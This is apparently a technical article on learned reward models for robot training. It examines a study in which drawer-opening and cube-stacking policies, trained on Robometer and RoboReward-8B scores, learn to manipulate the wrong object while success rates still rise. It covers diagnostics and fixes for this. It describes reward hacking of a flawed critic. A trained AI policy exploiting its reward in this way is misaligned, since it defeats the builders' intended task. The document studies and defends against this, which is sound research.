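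The formula doesn't determine how to divide the genuine failures among different kinds, because any failure that occurs only among the negatives has an ideal score of 0, whatever its share. In practice, a rare kind of failure produces few updates, so the network may never learn to score it low. Sampling failures as often as the policy makes them is a poor default, because most early failures are attempts that made no progress, and those are the easiest to reject.

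Fixed quotas for each kind of example avoid this. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses them to stop the plentiful successful examples from crowding out failures and recoveries. Little published evidence supports any particular numbers. A reasonable start is an equal share for each kind of failure, followed by a larger share for any kind that the model misjudges on held-out examples. Because those examples then influence the training, the final measurement requires a separate, unused set.

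### Training a drawer robot on Robometer

Luo and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens when a reward model misses one kind of failure. Their evaluation, CriticHack (October 2026), trains a robot policy on a frozen reward model and measures the outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never receives.

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It uses a diffusion policy, which produces each short burst of movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations alone, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The only reward came at the end of an attempt, when Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames. For comparison, other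 runs used the true reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm.

| Policy | Right drawer, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
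| Trained on the true reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the noise. Including three later repetitions of each, all eight Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by 7.4 to 13.5 points, while the eight runs on the true reward changed them by −0.4 to +4.1. Like Robometer, RoboReward-8B raised wrong-object failures, adding about two wrong-drawer attempts for every new success.

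For the physical test, Luo and colleagues used a full-scale cabinet matched to the simulated one and ran the trained policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the true reward. The uncertainty range of about 4 to 25 points supports an increase but leaves its size unclear.

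They also repeated the simulated experiment from a different starting policy, which earlier work had already trained on both reward models. Wrong-object failures rose by a smaller 3.8 points. Most new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had achieved nothing before training. Across the same 2,560 starting situations, training turned 302 such attempts into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy did improve, but the success rate alone would not have revealed the added wrong-drawer failures.

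### How a good overall score hid the problem

Before training, Robometer looked accurate on this policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850 across all failures. On wrong-object failures alone, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both numbers are correct, because the overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Write *S* for successes, *W* for wrong-object failures, *N* for all other failures and λ for the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Then

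$$A_{\text{overall}} = \lambda\, A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{S,N}$$

The policy's 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ, the wrong-object share of failures, is 72/424, or 17%. The term for the other failures is then (0.850 − 0.170 × 0.539)/0.830, or 0.91. Most of those attempts made little progress, and Robometer rejected them easily.

With these proportions, the overall AUROC can be fairly high even if Robometer does badly on wrong drawers. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success. The overall AUROC also depends on the policy, which determines how many failures of each kind there are. With the same AUROC for each kind of failure but equal numbers of the two kinds, it would be 0.73.

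Reporting each failure type separately fixes this, but requires more recordings than a pooled figure. With 88 successes and 72 wrong-drawer attempts, the uncertainty range around the 0.539 was about 0.45 to 0.63. That many examples are enough to distinguish a useless reward model from a good one, but not a good one from a slightly better one.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of the policy trained on it, and they recommend held-out accuracy as a guide to how useful the model will be. CriticHack is consistent with this, since both learned rewards improved the policy's success rate. But neither average error nor success rate shows what the remaining failures look like.

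### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of training. The policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty, β times its KL divergence from the initial policy, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(τ) is the initial policy's probability of producing trajectory τ, and *r* is the reward. Training makes each trajectory more or less likely according to its reward, and a smaller β strengthens this effect.

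Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its kind, the formula with β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, and lower the other failures from 69% to 47%. The real training runs ended with 27% successes, 25% wrong-drawer failures and 48% other failures.

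For a small amount of training, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

$$\frac{d\,\log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome *c* becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average score of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts could become more common while scoring below successes, because they only had to outscore the average attempt, and most attempts were failures that scored close to zero.

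Under heavier optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy network and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. In one of these runs, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A builder would notice that drop in successes, but the milder case is more dangerous because success keeps rising.

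The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. It can only account for existing behaviour becoming more or less common, whereas training the full network also produces new behaviour. For the main drawer experiment, a version using every attempt's own score predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, and the measured rise over all eight runs was 10.2 points. For one of the control rewards, it predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 15.5 points.

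### Checking the reward on the initial policy

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so a builder can apply it before any training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

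In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The simulator labeled the attempts. On a physical robot, a person could label them by watching the videos. Robometer's scores on real footage of the untrained policy would also have revealed the problem, because wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.59 and successes averaged 0.34, compared with 0.10 overall.

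Deciding which attempts to compare a wrong attempt with takes some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the average of them all. In Luo and colleagues' other task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either nearly the same red or blue. When they swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly kept choosing the same position. A stack of the wrong cube therefore replaces a stack of the right one, so the comparison is with successful stacks.

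Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position. With the target first and a near-red decoy second, the rule therefore predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. With the positions swapped, the rule predicted no such increase, and training on Robometer eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to at least 84%.

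The table lists all nine studies in which the researchers trained the full policy network. Two use a repaired version of Robometer's reward, explained below. The wrong-object scores in the second and third stacking rows are averages of the paper's scores by cube and position.

| Study | Average score of wrong-object failures | Score they had to exceed | Prediction | Wrong-object rate before and after |
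|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, other starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
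| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, both decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held when judged against runs on the true reward. The repaired drawer reward and the true reward produced the same small rise. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, and the two for Robometer's plain score on the drawer task afterwards. The record is good but narrow, since it covers two tasks and four of the studies start from the same drawer policy.

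The result of the check also depended on which comparison they chose. If they had compared wrong-cube stacks with all attempts, the averages would have been about 0.34 and 0.30 in the two middle stacking rows, and the check would have raised two false alarms. A builder who can't tell which outcomes compete should swap the objects, as Luo and colleagues did, and see whether the policy's choice follows the object or the position.

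The check can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces, because there are no examples of it to average over. Repeating the check on rollouts from partway through training would catch some failures that appear later.

### Changing only the instruction

Another test is to score the same recording with different instructions. When Luo and colleagues rescored the drawer attempts that showed the limits of random swaps, changing the named drawer had little effect on Robometer's score.

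| Instruction given to Robometer | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Failed attempts that opened the top drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Attempts at the middle drawer score even higher when the instruction names the top drawer. If the score followed the instruction, the second row would reverse the order of the first. RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake. Under "open the top drawer", it gives an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top one.

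The table also shows why subtracting the score for a competing instruction makes the reward worse. The first row minus the second is 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for a success and +0.017 for a wrong-drawer failure, so the failure scores higher.

The top drawer started partly open and may have moved only 20 mm further, while a successful attempt opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. Robometer may therefore have been scoring how much drawer movement it could detect. That would explain the order within each row, but which drawer the instruction named would still have almost no influence on the score.

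The cup row shows how Robometer could pass earlier tests. Liang and colleagues scored randomly chosen tasks against one another's instructions, and Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs better than the other models they compared. They also show examples in which a robot smoothly performs the wrong task and Robometer's progress score stays low. They had documented that RoboReward gave high scores to wrong-object attempts and that this harmed training. But a test with only unrelated instructions wouldn't have revealed the same weakness in their own model.

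*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses a harder version of the test. It takes successful recordings from 35 simulated and real tasks and changes the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. A model passes on a recording only if its score rises more under the true instruction than under every altered one. A builder can copy this test without recording any failures.

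The benchmark's published category scores are harder to use. In the category that contains this test, Robometer scores 40.4, RoboReward-8B −9.5 and the leading model, Flora, 71.9. The category also covers separating success from failure and naming the current step of a task, so a low score doesn't show which of these a model did badly on. The pass rule also counts a tie as a failure, which penalizes a model that returns only a few distinct grades.

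### What the training negatives lacked

Robometer's random swaps seldom produce a negative example with the same action on a neighbouring object. The policy trained on RoboReward-8B opened the wrong drawer as often as the one trained on Robometer, even though RoboReward's rewritten instructions should have covered this case better.

RoboReward gave wrong-drawer attempts an average of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as it gave successes. That is 4.8 out of 5, which partial credit for near-misses doesn't explain, because the average would have been nearer 3 if the model had learned to treat the wrong drawer as a partial success. It was lenient in general, since the averages imply about 3.9 for the remaining failures.

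More plausibly, the training data held too few contrasts between similar objects. The conflicting rules in Lee and colleagues' checking prompt may have excluded some of these pairs. The distinction may also be hard for the underlying model. Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models have known difficulty with spatial terms. Lee and colleagues also kept the image encoder fixed during training, so their negatives couldn't change what it extracts from a picture.

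The stacking scores suggest that Robometer has trouble when the wrong object looks similar to the right one. When the policy stacked a near-red decoy, Robometer gave it 0.52 or 0.67, depending on position. Blue decoys received 0.12 or 0.17. Robometer can evidently use the object's identity when the colours differ clearly, so negatives with an obviously different object may teach it little.

Luo and colleagues recommend negatives that show the same action on another object, but they didn't retrain either reward model to test this. Their closest evidence is a small success classifier for the drawer task, trained on 384 attempts that the simulator labelled. Many came from policies trained on learned rewards, so they probably included wrong-drawer failures. Training a policy on this classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Labelled failures of the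 right kind can therefore remove the problem for one task. But the classifier takes no instruction, so the result doesn't show that similar negatives would teach a general reward model to use the drawer's name.

Demonstrating the same action on every similar object in the scene produces such negatives without anyone having to stage a failure. With 50 successful demonstrations for each of three drawers, each drawer's instruction has 50 positives and 100 negatives. A filter for highly similar negatives, such as the one in *CounterAlign*, could remove these pairs by mistake.

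### A model trained on wrong-object negatives

Xu and colleagues added wrong-object negatives to the training data for a general reward model. They took successful recordings and edited the images over part of the task, so that the robot appears to handle the wrong object, close its gripper on nothing or fail to let go. Other edits replace the target object. The edited frames keep the original instruction.

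Their labels range from −1 to 1. A frame 40% of the way through a successful recording has the value 0.4, and the matching frame in the wrong-object version has −0.4. If a robot 30% of the way through a task switches to the wrong object and continues to the 40% point, its value falls from 0.3 to −0.4. The value keeps falling as the robot continues with the wrong object, whereas Robometer's score rises as the wrong drawer opens.

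Image editing could leave visible traces that reveal the label. Xu and colleagues also edit recordings in ways that shouldn't affect the reward, by changing the background, hiding part of the scene or recolouring other objects, and these frames keep their positive values. A model that treated any sign of editing as failure would score these frames incorrectly.

They then trained policies on the reward model in three simulated two-arm tasks, with and without the edited recordings in its training data. The edited recordings raised average success from 72.2% to 80.6% without information about what the robot had done earlier in the attempt, and from 75.1% to 86.8% with it. On a physical insertion task the gains were small, from 46 to 50 successful insertions out of 80 without that information and from 67 to 71 with it.

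These results support adding edited failures, but they don't isolate the effect of the wrong-object ones. Xu and colleagues added all the types of edit at once and reported success rates, not how often the robot chose the wrong object. Their model also receives a reference image of the finished task, so it could reject the wrong drawer by comparing images. Testing the model with a changed instruction and no reference image would show whether the negatives had improved its use of the instruction.

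### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the check, its builder may not be able to retrain it. Training the policy more gently only slows the problem, since wrong-drawer failures grew at every checkpoint as the policies moved away from their starting point. Luo and colleagues found a fix that alters the images, needs no labels, and leaves Robometer unchanged.

After each attempt, their program restores the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again and passes them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened the top drawer when the instruction named another, the new frames show the arm moving while the top drawer stays where it was. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts by the initial policy fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average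 for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Policies trained on this reward improved their success on the drawer task by 14.1 points, with a 1.9-point change in wrong-object failures, nearly the same as with the true reward. On the stacking layout where training on Robometer had made policies worse, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-cube stacks remained. The simulator was needed only for training. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original scores.

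Two controls show that the fix depends on returning the objects. Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not fix the problem on either task. Training on a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the initial 88 successes, the policy had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm.

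The method needs a simulator that can restore past states, so it doesn't apply to training directly on a real robot. The program also has to know which objects the instruction names, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" and much harder for "tidy the desk". The repair also hides any damage to the objects it puts back. If the robot knocks a mug off the cabinet while opening the correct drawer, the new frames show the mug in its original place and the attempt can earn full reward. To penalise that, a builder would also have to score the original frames with a model trained on negatives that include falling mugs.
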